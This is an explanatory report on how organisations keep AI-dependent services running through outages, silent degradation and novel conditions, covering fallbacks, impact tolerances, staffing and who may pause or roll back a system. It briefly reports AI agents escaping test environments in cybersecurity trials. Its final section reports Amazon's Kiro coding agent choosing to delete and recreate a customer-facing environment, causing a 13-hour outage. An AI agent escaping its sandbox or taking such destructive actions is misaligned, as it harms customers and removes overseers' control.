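# How people and organisations keep AI systems working through disruption

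## What disruption does to an AI system, and where people come in

Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read scans, and taxi companies use it to drive cars. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts the data, software, tools, memory and human oversight around a trained model as parts of an AI system, and any of these can fail. Responsibility usually falls on the organisation that builds or supplies the AI (the provider) and the one that uses it in its own work (the deployer).

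A disruption is an event that pushes an AI system or its surroundings outside normal operation, such as an outage, a faulty update, a surge in demand or an unfamiliar situation. Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service going at an acceptable level during a disruption and to restore it afterwards. Much of that ability depends on people. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide what to do, and often people have to do the work by hand until the system is running again.

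### Accuracy, reliability and resilience

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes these three ideas in its guidance on AI risk, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, and reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For example, a tool that reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly is 95% accurate. It is reliable if it keeps doing so month after month, on the kinds of patients and scanners its makers tested it on.

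Resilience concerns what happens on the morning the tool is down, or in the week after a new scanner arrives, and neither figure measures that. NIST describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The definition covers both the AI and the setting in which it works, but the setting matters more to anyone who depends on the service. If a hospital's tool fails completely but its radiologists still read every scan in time, the service is resilient even though the tool is not. A reliable tool can also leave a service fragile, if it fails so rarely that staff forget how to work without it.

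A reliability figure also goes out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues point out that changing a model, prompt, tool or workflow may invalidate the evidence engineers gathered on the previous version.

### Four kinds of disruption

The simplest case is an AI that is unavailable. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbots of the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were all down at once, as Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway*. When an AI is down, people need a fallback, meaning another way of doing the work, and someone with the authority to decide when to switch to it. An office that kept Claude in reserve in case ChatGPT failed could have had neither that morning. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause. The outages may have been a coincidence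 or a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, such as a hidden dependency.

Silent degradation is a fall in the quality of an AI system's output while the system still appears to be running normally, as when technical faults at Anthropic worsened some of Claude's answers in 2025. People have to notice the fall, and they can only do that if they have some independent idea of what a good answer looks like. Pan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

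An AI system can also meet conditions it was not designed for. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings cited the robotaxi company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. A blackout in the same city in December 2025 caused difficulty for many of Waymo's robotaxis at once. Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that engineers typically design AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, which does not cover truly new situations. In such a situation, the system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People then have to decide what to do, quickly and perhaps in many places at once. Stress narrows their attention and worsens their judgement, so their presence is little guarantee of a good outcome. Many organisations promise a "human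 in the loop", a person who must approve the AI's actions or can correct them as they happen. However, Cummings described a case in which people could monitor autonomous vehicles but had no means of preventing a crash.

Finally, a change can make a capable model start to fail, for example when someone updates the documents it searches or alters the request format that a connected program accepts. The AI may also make the change itself. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, got out of their test environment and affected real systems. People need a record of what changed and the authority to undo it. The quickest remedy is often a rollback, a return to an earlier version known to work, though it does not retrieve an email that an agent has already sent.

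One kind of disruption easily turns into another. A bad update may appear only as silent degradation, and a deployer that switches off a degraded system makes it unavailable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In each of these cases a person ends up doing work that the machine normally does. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why that person will often be in a poor position to do it. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator, who supervises the system from day to day, is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to watch the machine as well.

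The operator is then poorly prepared for a takeover, the moment when they assume the task. Skills decay without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots. After years of watching a screen, an expert may perform like a novice. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who answers an alarm doesn't have that time. And since the alarm probably means that something is wrong, the job now calls for more skill than usual.

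Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, no person can check a computer's decisions as it makes them if a company installed it because it decides faster than a person and uses more information. Automatic control can even "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's wish for graceful degradation, unless the system gives people an obvious warning as its service gradually declines.

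She proposed that the machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in flight, she recommended that operators practise regularly, either by taking manual control for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

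The paper is brief, draws on earlier studies of plant operators and attention, and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument applies best where people only supervise, since someone who drafts a letter with a chatbot and rewrites half of it is still practising. But the supervising role is spreading, and a colonoscopy study offers some evidence for Bainbridge's account. Doctors who had grown used to AI help found fewer growths when they worked without it. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. That concern applies with some force to any profession whose juniors now learn the job with AI from the start.

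### High-reliability organisations

Training an individual only goes so far if the organisation discourages that person from speaking up. From the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she began the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and that Karl Weick soon joined them. Their cases included aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld identified five habits behind the good record of these "high-reliability organisations". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich set them out for AI researchers in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019):

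1. *Preoccupation with failure.* Staff report every mistake and study near misses. They take a quiet spell as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough.
2. *Reluctance to simplify.* The organisation employs people of different backgrounds so that they will interpret the same event differently, and it has them challenge each other's conclusions.
3. *Sensitivity to operations.* A small group always knows in detail what the system is doing, and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain it.
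4. *Commitment to resilience.* Teams practise surprise. They rehearse putting familiar procedures together in new ways and forming a new team at short notice.
5. *Deference to expertise.* Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations, and people decide on matters they know about, whatever their rank.

Dietterich wanted people and AI together to work like this, with the AI also able to call a halt. He also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. His example was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where they caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. A police force might cope with that by having staff check every alert, but an officer with a body camera cannot do this while facing someone who may be armed.

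The problem with the five habits is that researchers derived them from organisations chosen for their excellent records. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) still describes the field's subject as organisations with "extraordinarily few accidents". If every safe organisation in a sample encourages reporting, that shows little about whether reporting makes them safe until someone has checked whether unsafe organisations encourage it too.

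Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that one early definition of a high reliability organisation is too easy to meet. It covered any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any organisation doing hazardous work qualifies, they argue, because a failure is conceivable every second. They think a fair comparison would use accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is rather dangerous. They also object that the systems studied were stable and well understood, and that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. They say the research passed over the harder case of systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands. The sociologist Charles Perrow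 had called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought no organisation could prevent them all.

This last objection is strongest for AI, since providers replace their models often and cannot fully explain how any of them works. The habits are still sensible to try, though the research does not include an estimate of how much each one helps. Letting anyone report a fault, for example, takes little effort. At the National Academies workshop, the organisational psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding staff for being accident-free can instead teach them to keep quiet.

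### Four capacities, and the work they imply

Resilience engineering, a neighbouring school that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel did much to shape, starts from what an organisation does on ordinary days as well as bad ones. *RAG*, the epilogue to the handbook *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that required operations continue. A count of accidents cannot measure resilience in this sense, because an organisation with a clean record may only have been lucky. The method instead looks at four abilities, and Hollnagel (2010) holds that a system that lacks even one of them is not resilient, however good it is at the others.

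| Capacity | What it deals with | Work for the people around an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Threats and opportunities further ahead | Find out what depends on the AI, plan the fallback, settle who may stop the system, staff and train for failure, agree with outsiders how to reach each other |
| Monitor | Developments in the short term | Notice that the AI has got worse or that conditions have changed |
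| Respond | What is happening now | Take tasks over from the AI, limit the harm, restore the service |
| Learn | What has already happened | Find out why it happened and change the plans, the training and the system |

The table roughly follows the order of the work, with learning leading back to anticipation. Hollnagel's strict condition makes sense when you follow a single failure through it. A nurse may see that an AI's advice has become odd, but if nobody on the shift is allowed to switch it off, the advice keeps coming. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) also argues that detecting a problem is not enough without the authority to act on it. Engineers have begun to use similar words for the AI alone. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls an agent trustworthy to the extent that it can anticipate, withstand, recover from and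 adapt to disturbances. Even if an agent had all these abilities, the nurse would still lack the authority to switch it off.

Researchers have described the four capacities more often than they have tested them. The table is a good checklist, but it does not predict which organisation will recover faster.

### What the evidence can show

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people each made thirty chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. These players' share of good final moves fell from 69.6% over the ten decisions before the drop to 20.8% over the next five, then rose to 32.8% over the last five. Liu divides both later figures by the first, which gives 0.299 and 0.471. The average of the two is the group's score, 0.385, which means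 that the players kept less than two fifths of their earlier performance after the drop.

The moves players chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop, so the damage came from the advice. Some of the fall is lost help, though, because the starting figure comes from players who were getting good advice. Wrong advice also affected professionals in another of Liu's datasets, where 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology judged five cases on which the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 0.510 before the advice to 0.439 after it. Such experiments leave out nearly everything else about a workplace, including colleagues, authority to stop the system, and weeks in which to adapt.

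Incident records involve real stakes, which experiments lack, and they are useful for learning how things go wrong but not how often. Pan and colleagues warn that a count of incidents can't be converted to a rate unless someone also recorded how much the system was used. In their example, cars being tested by four companies in California left autonomous mode 479 times. Ranking the companies by raw counts gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

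A company can explain its own failure in more detail than outsiders can, because it holds the logs, but it also chooses what to publish. After the outages of 3 September, OpenAI said it had fixed a routing error within about an hour, and SpaceX blamed the Grok failure on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of the companies published a detailed account of the causes, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

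Outage data come from providers' status pages and from sites that collect users' complaints. These data can be used to calculate how often a service fails and how long it runs between failures, as *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes, drawing on OpenAI's status data among other material. However, the 340,000 reports about ChatGPT in September are complaints, and a popular service will draw more of them than an obscure one for the same fault. A status page may show nothing when answers get worse but the service stays up. Neither source records what the people who relied on the chatbots did that morning, or whether their work continued.

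## Finding out what depends on the AI and planning to work without it

An organisation can only plan for an outage if it knows which of its services the outage would stop. That is harder than it sounds, because AI tends to enter an organisation in pieces. One department buys a chatbot, a supplier adds an AI feature to software that everyone already uses, and somebody in accounts pastes letters into ChatGPT without telling anyone. The planning takes five steps:

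1. List the essential services in the words of the people who rely on them. For a bank, "customers can block a stolen card" is a service, while the chat software is only one way of providing it.
2. Trace where each service uses AI, down to the companies whose computers the AI runs on.
3. Set an impact tolerance for each service, which is the longest interruption or largest loss of quality that the organisation has decided the service can bear.
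4. Choose a fallback that can take over within that tolerance.
5. Name a trigger, the sign that tells staff to start the fallback.

An organisation that starts at step four will probably buy a second AI subscription, because that is easy, and not learn whether it helps until an outage happens.

### Tracing the AI behind each service

The most direct method is to sit with staff and follow a real case from the first message to the finished job, asking at each stage what they would do without the AI. The organisation also needs to ask its suppliers, since a help-desk product may rely on Claude or ChatGPT in the background. Network logs and expense claims show some unofficial use, but they miss employees who use AI on personal phones, and those employees will only say so if they won't be punished. Where the work is low-risk, a manager can also switch the AI off for an hour and see which tasks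 stop.

A list of dependencies that names only the chatbot leaves out most of what can fail. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes four layers behind a single chat window. The product handles logins, files and past conversations. Behind it, the provider's own software chooses a model, routes the request and limits how much each customer can use. Cloud companies supply computers, storage and networks, and other services look up web addresses and filter out malicious traffic. A fault in any of these layers can produce the same failed prompt, so a user can't tell from the screen what has broken or how long the repair will take.

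Many failures in AI services start in the infrastructure beneath them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in Microsoft's services for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider, a company that many people using ChatGPT that day had no reason to think about. The failure disrupted traffic in one region. After a first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic set off a second wave of errors. The episode lasted nearly seven hours.

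### The outage of 3 September 2026

Customers can see little of these layers, as the morning when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together shows. The table gives the main times from the companies' status pages and statements, in Pacific time.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
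| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 a.m. | Routing fix at about 8:17 a.m.; incident closed at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the explanations and adds that OpenAI recorded another period of errors after the first fix. Accounts differ on when OpenAI's incident ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* give 9:55. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and possibly for an hour and a half.

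The Memphis centre is the best candidate for a link. SpaceXAI, the current name of Grok's maker xAI, apologised to "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, so the failure there reached other companies, though SpaceXAI did not name them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026). Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, Anthropic had identified the cause within fifteen minutes but did not say what it was. It is reasonable to suspect that the Memphis outage took down part of Claude, but neither company confirmed it.

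The connection to OpenAI is weaker. ITPro reports a theory among users of the social network X that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, and a surge in demand can expose an unnoticed routing fault. But OpenAI's statement mentioned only the routing error. If millions of people were looking for a substitute, Google's Gemini might also have struggled. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* mentions complaints of slow and failed responses from Gemini, but Google had confirmed no widespread outage.

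Others blamed a failure at Microsoft's Azure cloud in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history for the day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its services were running normally. These accounts date from the first day or two after the outage, and OpenAI has since added a write-up to its incident record.

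### Why a second provider may not be independent

Suppose a company pays for both ChatGPT and Claude and switches to whichever is working. In early September, Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT had been available for 99.64% of the previous 90 days and Claude's website for 99.4%. If the two failed independently, both would be down for 0.36% of 0.6% of the time, or just under three minutes in 90 days, but their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes on 3 September alone.

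One morning of overlapping outages does not prove that the failures are connected. Two independent services with those figures could both be down for the same 34 minutes about once every three years, and more often if both tend to fail at busy times of day. Grok's failure in the same half hour makes chance a less likely explanation. Anyone planning a fallback should treat the three-minute figure as the best case and assume that an overlap like September's can happen again.

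Providers can share a computing centre, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI do in Memphis, or a service closer to the user. According to NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year*, a Cloudflare failure in November 2025 disrupted OpenAI and a wide range of unrelated sites. Providers that share no equipment still share customers. If thousands of companies have chosen the same substitute, it receives their traffic within the same few minutes when their main provider fails. Users suspected this kind of overload in September.

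A buyer can reduce the risk by asking each provider which cloud companies it uses and where, and by choosing two with different answers. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should map their dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath the AI provider. But providers disclose only part of this information, and Notebookcheck considers shared dependencies nearly impossible to identify from outside. Dependencies also change. For example, either side can end the contract between Anthropic and SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Notebookcheck suggests running a small model on the organisation's own computers, which gives worse answers but doesn't need an outside data centre.

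### How often to expect an outage

A planner needs some idea of how often the AI will fail. The most widely repeated figures come from Ookla, whose site Downdetector collects user complaints. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the company analysed 3.72 million US complaints made between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Four AI services had a combined six major disruption days in the first three months of 2025, and 51 in the same months of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

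Ookla's figures do not show that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT, because they reflect growth in users as well as failures. Ookla counts a day as a major disruption when complaints exceed ten times the service's own median over the whole period. ChatGPT's median was 2,157 complaints a day in April 2025 and 1,166 a year later, according to NoCode.tech, so it needed somewhere between 12,000 and 22,000 complaints in a day to meet that threshold. Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025, which kept its median low, so as its users multiplied, a fairly ordinary fault could count as a major disruption. The method also leaves out disruptions that did not affect the United States, and it cannot distinguish an outage from a surge of customers hitting their usage limits.

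Uptime figures are more useful for planning. ChatGPT's 99.64% amounts to just under eight hours of trouble in 90 days, and the 99.4% for Claude's website to about thirteen. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives a figure of 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours, for the connection that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, over the 90 days to late April. By early September the equivalent figure was 99.5%, or about 11 hours. By these figures, Claude has more trouble than ChatGPT, but far less than twenty times as much. The providers calculate the figures themselves and average them over all models and customers, so one customer's experience may be much worse.

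A total also doesn't show how long each interruption lasted. A Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study cited by NoCode.tech found that ChatGPT had fewer incidents than Claude, but they took longer to resolve. A fallback that takes an hour to start is of little use against frequent twenty-minute failures, though it would have been well worth starting on 23 July.

### Setting the tolerance and choosing the fallback

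An organisation should base an impact tolerance on the harm to the person waiting. If it bases the tolerance on what it can already manage, every service will meet it. A bank might decide that a customer with a stolen card can wait ten minutes and that a customer who wants an old statement can wait two days, even though the same chatbot serves both. The bank also needs a limit for quality, such as the share of wrong answers it will accept from a substitute before closing the service.

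The four main fallbacks differ roughly as follows. The entries are judgements for a typical office service, and some would differ for a hospital or a factory.

| Fallback | Cost | Time to switch | Quality | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | Low fees, plus continuing work to adapt and test it | Seconds to minutes if already connected, otherwise days | Close to normal, though answers may be inconsistent with earlier ones | A few engineers |
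| Simpler automated system, such as a menu, fixed rules or a small local model | Moderate to build, cheap to run | Minutes | Good for common requests, poor for the rest | Some, for the requests it can't handle |
| Manual work | High, because trained people must be available all year | Minutes if they are on shift, hours if they are not | Good if they are in practice, but slow | Many |
| Suspending the service | Nothing to maintain, but lost income and harm to people waiting | Immediate | None | A few, to inform people and handle emergencies |

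A second provider looks best of the four options on most counts, but it is the only one that may fail in the same event as the first provider. It makes sense as protection against the common case, a short outage at one company, and it needs a further backup that does not use a large AI provider at all. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, and NoCode.tech warns that automatic switching can cause inconsistent output, extra cost and problems over where data may be stored. For features nobody urgently needs, such as suggested replies, it recommends showing that the feature is unavailable.

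A manual fallback is limited by staffing. An organisation that adopted AI to read ten times as many documents never had the staff to read them all by hand, so it has to decide which tenth to read. The remaining staff may also be out of practice. For some services, suspension is the responsible choice. For example, a late answer about a drug dose is usually better than a confident-sounding one from a system that nobody has checked.

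The trigger for switching should be something the organisation can observe for itself. On 3 September, complaints rose on Downdetector before the providers' status pages showed anything, according to Notebookcheck, so an organisation waiting for its provider to announce an outage would have lost time that morning. A better rule might be to switch when the failure rate has stayed above one request in ten for five minutes, or when replies take three times as long as usual. Slow service needs its own rule because people will put up with it for a long time while work piles up. The plan also needs a rule for switching back, or staff may return to the AI during a brief recovery, like the one on 23 July, and have to leave it again.

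### A support desk without its AI

A support desk might receive 1,000 cases an hour, of which AI resolves 80% and staff handle the other 200. The desk has enough staff for 250 cases an hour, which is sufficient on a normal day. If the AI fails for three hours, all 1,000 cases an hour go to those staff.

In that time 3,000 cases arrive and the staff finish 750, leaving a backlog of 2,250. When the AI comes back, the staff again receive 200 new cases an hour and have capacity for only 50 more, so clearing the backlog takes 45 hours of operation. If the AI can take its usual 80% of the backlog as well, only 450 cases remain for the staff, and they need nine hours. The desk should therefore find out beforehand whether the restored AI can work on old cases and has the spare capacity to do it, because this matters more than almost anything the staff can do.

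Each hour without AI also adds 750 cases to the queue, which is three hours of work for the whole team. If the desk has promised a reply within two hours and takes cases in order, it can no longer keep that promise for anyone who writes more than 40 minutes into a continuing outage. A trigger delayed for an hour to confirm the outage therefore comes too late.

Triage, which means sorting cases by urgency, changes who waits. Suppose one case in five is urgent, such as a locked account or suspected fraud, which makes 600 over the three hours. If staff take cases in order of arrival, they answer only 150 of the urgent ones before the AI returns. If they take urgent cases first, they can answer all 600 and 150 others. The backlog is 2,250 either way, but with triage it contains no urgent cases.

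To shrink the backlog, the desk has to keep some cases from reaching a person. If a notice on the website and a few prepared replies settle 400 routine cases an hour, the staff face 600 an hour instead of 1,000.

| Plan for the three hours | Cases waiting at the end | Urgent cases waiting | Hours for staff alone to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 2,250 | 450 | 45 |
| Urgent cases first | 2,250 | 0 | 45 |
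| Urgent first, with prepared replies to routine cases | 1,050 | 0 | 21 |

Sorting takes time too. If reading a case to judge its urgency takes a twentieth as long as resolving it, sorting 1,000 cases an hour takes as much time as resolving 50. The team can then resolve 200 an hour, just enough to cover the urgent cases, and everything else waits. Letting customers choose a category on a form avoids most of this work, though some will mark routine problems, such as a forgotten password, as urgent. The plan fails if urgent cases exceed a quarter of the total, because the staff could not keep up with them even if sorting took no time.

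The arithmetic assumes that staff resolve the AI's cases as quickly as their own and that customers write only once. In practice, customers who hear nothing write again, which lengthens the queue.

### What people do when the AI disappears

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST studied what heavy users of LLMs would do if they had to stop using them. Ten people gave up these tools for four working days, wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and gave interviews afterwards. The researchers collected 200 diary entries and almost nine hours of recordings.

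Participants often found they had underestimated how long their tasks took without AI. An English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so much longer. Some put work off until the study ended. Others accepted a lower standard, like the graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Asking a colleague for help felt like imposing, but two participants who did found people more helpful than the AI. Participants also said they understood their work better without AI and felt it was more their own.

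The underestimates are the most useful finding for a planner. If staff underestimate how much the AI speeds them up, a questionnaire about manual capacity will give figures that are too high, so it is safer to time them on a few real tasks. Postponed work also matters because it arrives after the outage, when staff are already clearing a backlog.

The study is small and its participants are unusual. Six were students, all were between 22 and 36, and the researchers had chosen them for their dependence on LLMs. They had agreed to the break and knew it would last four days, unlike someone who suddenly loses a tool while working to a deadline. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, so the design may have missed people whose work would have stopped completely. The 200 entries also don't measure how often people missed the AI, because participants had to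 write at least five a day, which comes to exactly 200 for ten people over four days.

A larger test came when Italy's government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, then lifted the ban four weeks later. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same sixteen weeks, to cancel out anything that affected all three. During the ban, Italians' output of code contributions and new projects fell by 6.4%, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, reviewing and discussing other people's work rose by 9.6%.

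Italian developers averaged about six such contributions a week, so a fall of 6.4% means roughly two fewer every five weeks. The average covers every active developer, including those who had never opened ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger for those who relied on it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban using data on more than 36,000 users and found a different result. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Bonabi and colleagues object that the study compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it, which they argue is too short a window for software projects. That objection is fair when judging ChatGPT's value over months, but the short window is more relevant to planning for an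 outage of a few hours or days. The results over those days show no sign of a general collapse in productivity.

Neither result transfers easily to 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and most programmers who used it asked it questions or copied short pieces of code. A team whose agents now write whole programs would lose far more. Both studies also count activity on public projects, where a day's delay seldom harms anyone.

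People may also retain some of what they learn from working with an AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This somewhat eases the worry about skill decay at desks where AI advises people. It is less reassuring for the desk in the example above, where the AI resolves four fifths of the cases alone and the staff never see how.

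### What rules and guidance require

EU law requires financial firms to do much of this planning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to identify the business functions that depend on information technology and to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, and must test its continuity plans at least once a year.

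UK regulators require a bank or insurer to start by identifying its "important business services", those whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information behind each service and sets an impact tolerance, which must include a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Three AI providers failing together was perhaps hard to imagine when many firms wrote their scenarios, but it is difficult to call implausible after September 2026.

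Both sets of rules cover AI because they cover technology in general, and both let the firm choose its fallback. But they would help firms find different gaps. A register of contracts will not show that an employee uses a free chatbot on a personal phone, because there is no contract. Mapping a service from end to end could reveal this use, provided whoever does the mapping talks to the people doing the work.

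In power stations and factories, a failed AI can cause physical damage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published non-binding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, add failsafes so that the AI can fail without stopping critical operations, and include AI failures in their incident plans. In effect, it advises keeping the conventional control system able to run the plant without the AI. That control system is the simpler automated system in the table of fallbacks.

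Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of working without their computers, although the evidence concerns electronic patient records, not AI. For *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that described an event while the records were down. In 35 of those, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. Only 21 indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully. The true success rate is probably higher, because people seldom file safety reports about outages that go smoothly. Nearly half of the events involved laboratory orders and results, and staff often had difficulty matching samples or results to patients. The computer had been doing this matching without anyone thinking of it as a separate task, and a hospital that lists only the obvious uses of an AI tool could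 miss the same kind of work.

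## Deciding who may stop, override or change the system, and who answers for it

A hospital's downtime procedure is no use until somebody declares that downtime has begun, and on a night shift it may be unclear who should do this. An organisation should tell staff in advance who may act, as well as what the trigger is, because people tend to wait for someone more senior during a disruption.

Five decisions each need a named owner: pausing the AI, which stops it taking on work and moves everyone to the fallback; overriding it, which rejects a single output while the system keeps running; rolling back to an earlier version; approving a risky change; and restarting after a stop. Each owner needs enough authority, information and time. When one of these is missing, the signs are usually visible well before an accident.

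| Decision | Authority | Information | Time | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | To stop the AI without asking a manager | The agreed trigger, and who relies on the AI | Minutes, at any hour | Staff see the fault and phone round for permission while bad output continues |
| Override | To act on one's own judgement | The case itself as well as the AI's conclusion | Enough to examine each case | Staff almost never override, or accept answers they privately doubt |
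| Roll back | To undo another team's work | A log of recent changes and a version known to work | Usually under an hour | Engineers keep patching the new version because nobody will order its removal |
| Approve a risky change | To refuse it or delay a launch | What the change could affect and how to undo it | Hours or days | Approvals take seconds, and nobody can remember a refusal |
| Restart | To keep the AI off when others want it back | Evidence that the cause is gone, and the size of the backlog | No deadline that forces the answer | The service returns and fails again |

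Pausing a system should require less seniority than restarting it, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a fault that continues. Even so, a needless 20-minute pause at the support desk in the earlier example leaves 250 extra cases, which the staff alone would need five hours to clear. An employee whose manager blames them for that is unlikely to pause the system again. Some pauses, such as Waymo's suspension of its service during the San Francisco blackout, are too large for one person on a shift to decide. Those need a senior owner who can be reached by phone at night.

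Each decision needs a deputy as well as an owner, and a rule for what anyone present may do if neither answers within, say, five minutes. A hospital can stop using its scan reader, but only the provider can roll back the model, so the contract should give the decision's owner a contact at the provider who has the authority to do it. Some people have the information but not the authority. In 2025, for example, OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts about an update.

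### The Kiro incident

A dispute at Amazon shows what can happen when nobody is clearly responsible for approving a risky change. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a disruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, meaning the computing resources and settings in which a program runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected a tool that customers use to examine their cloud costs, in parts of mainland China, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

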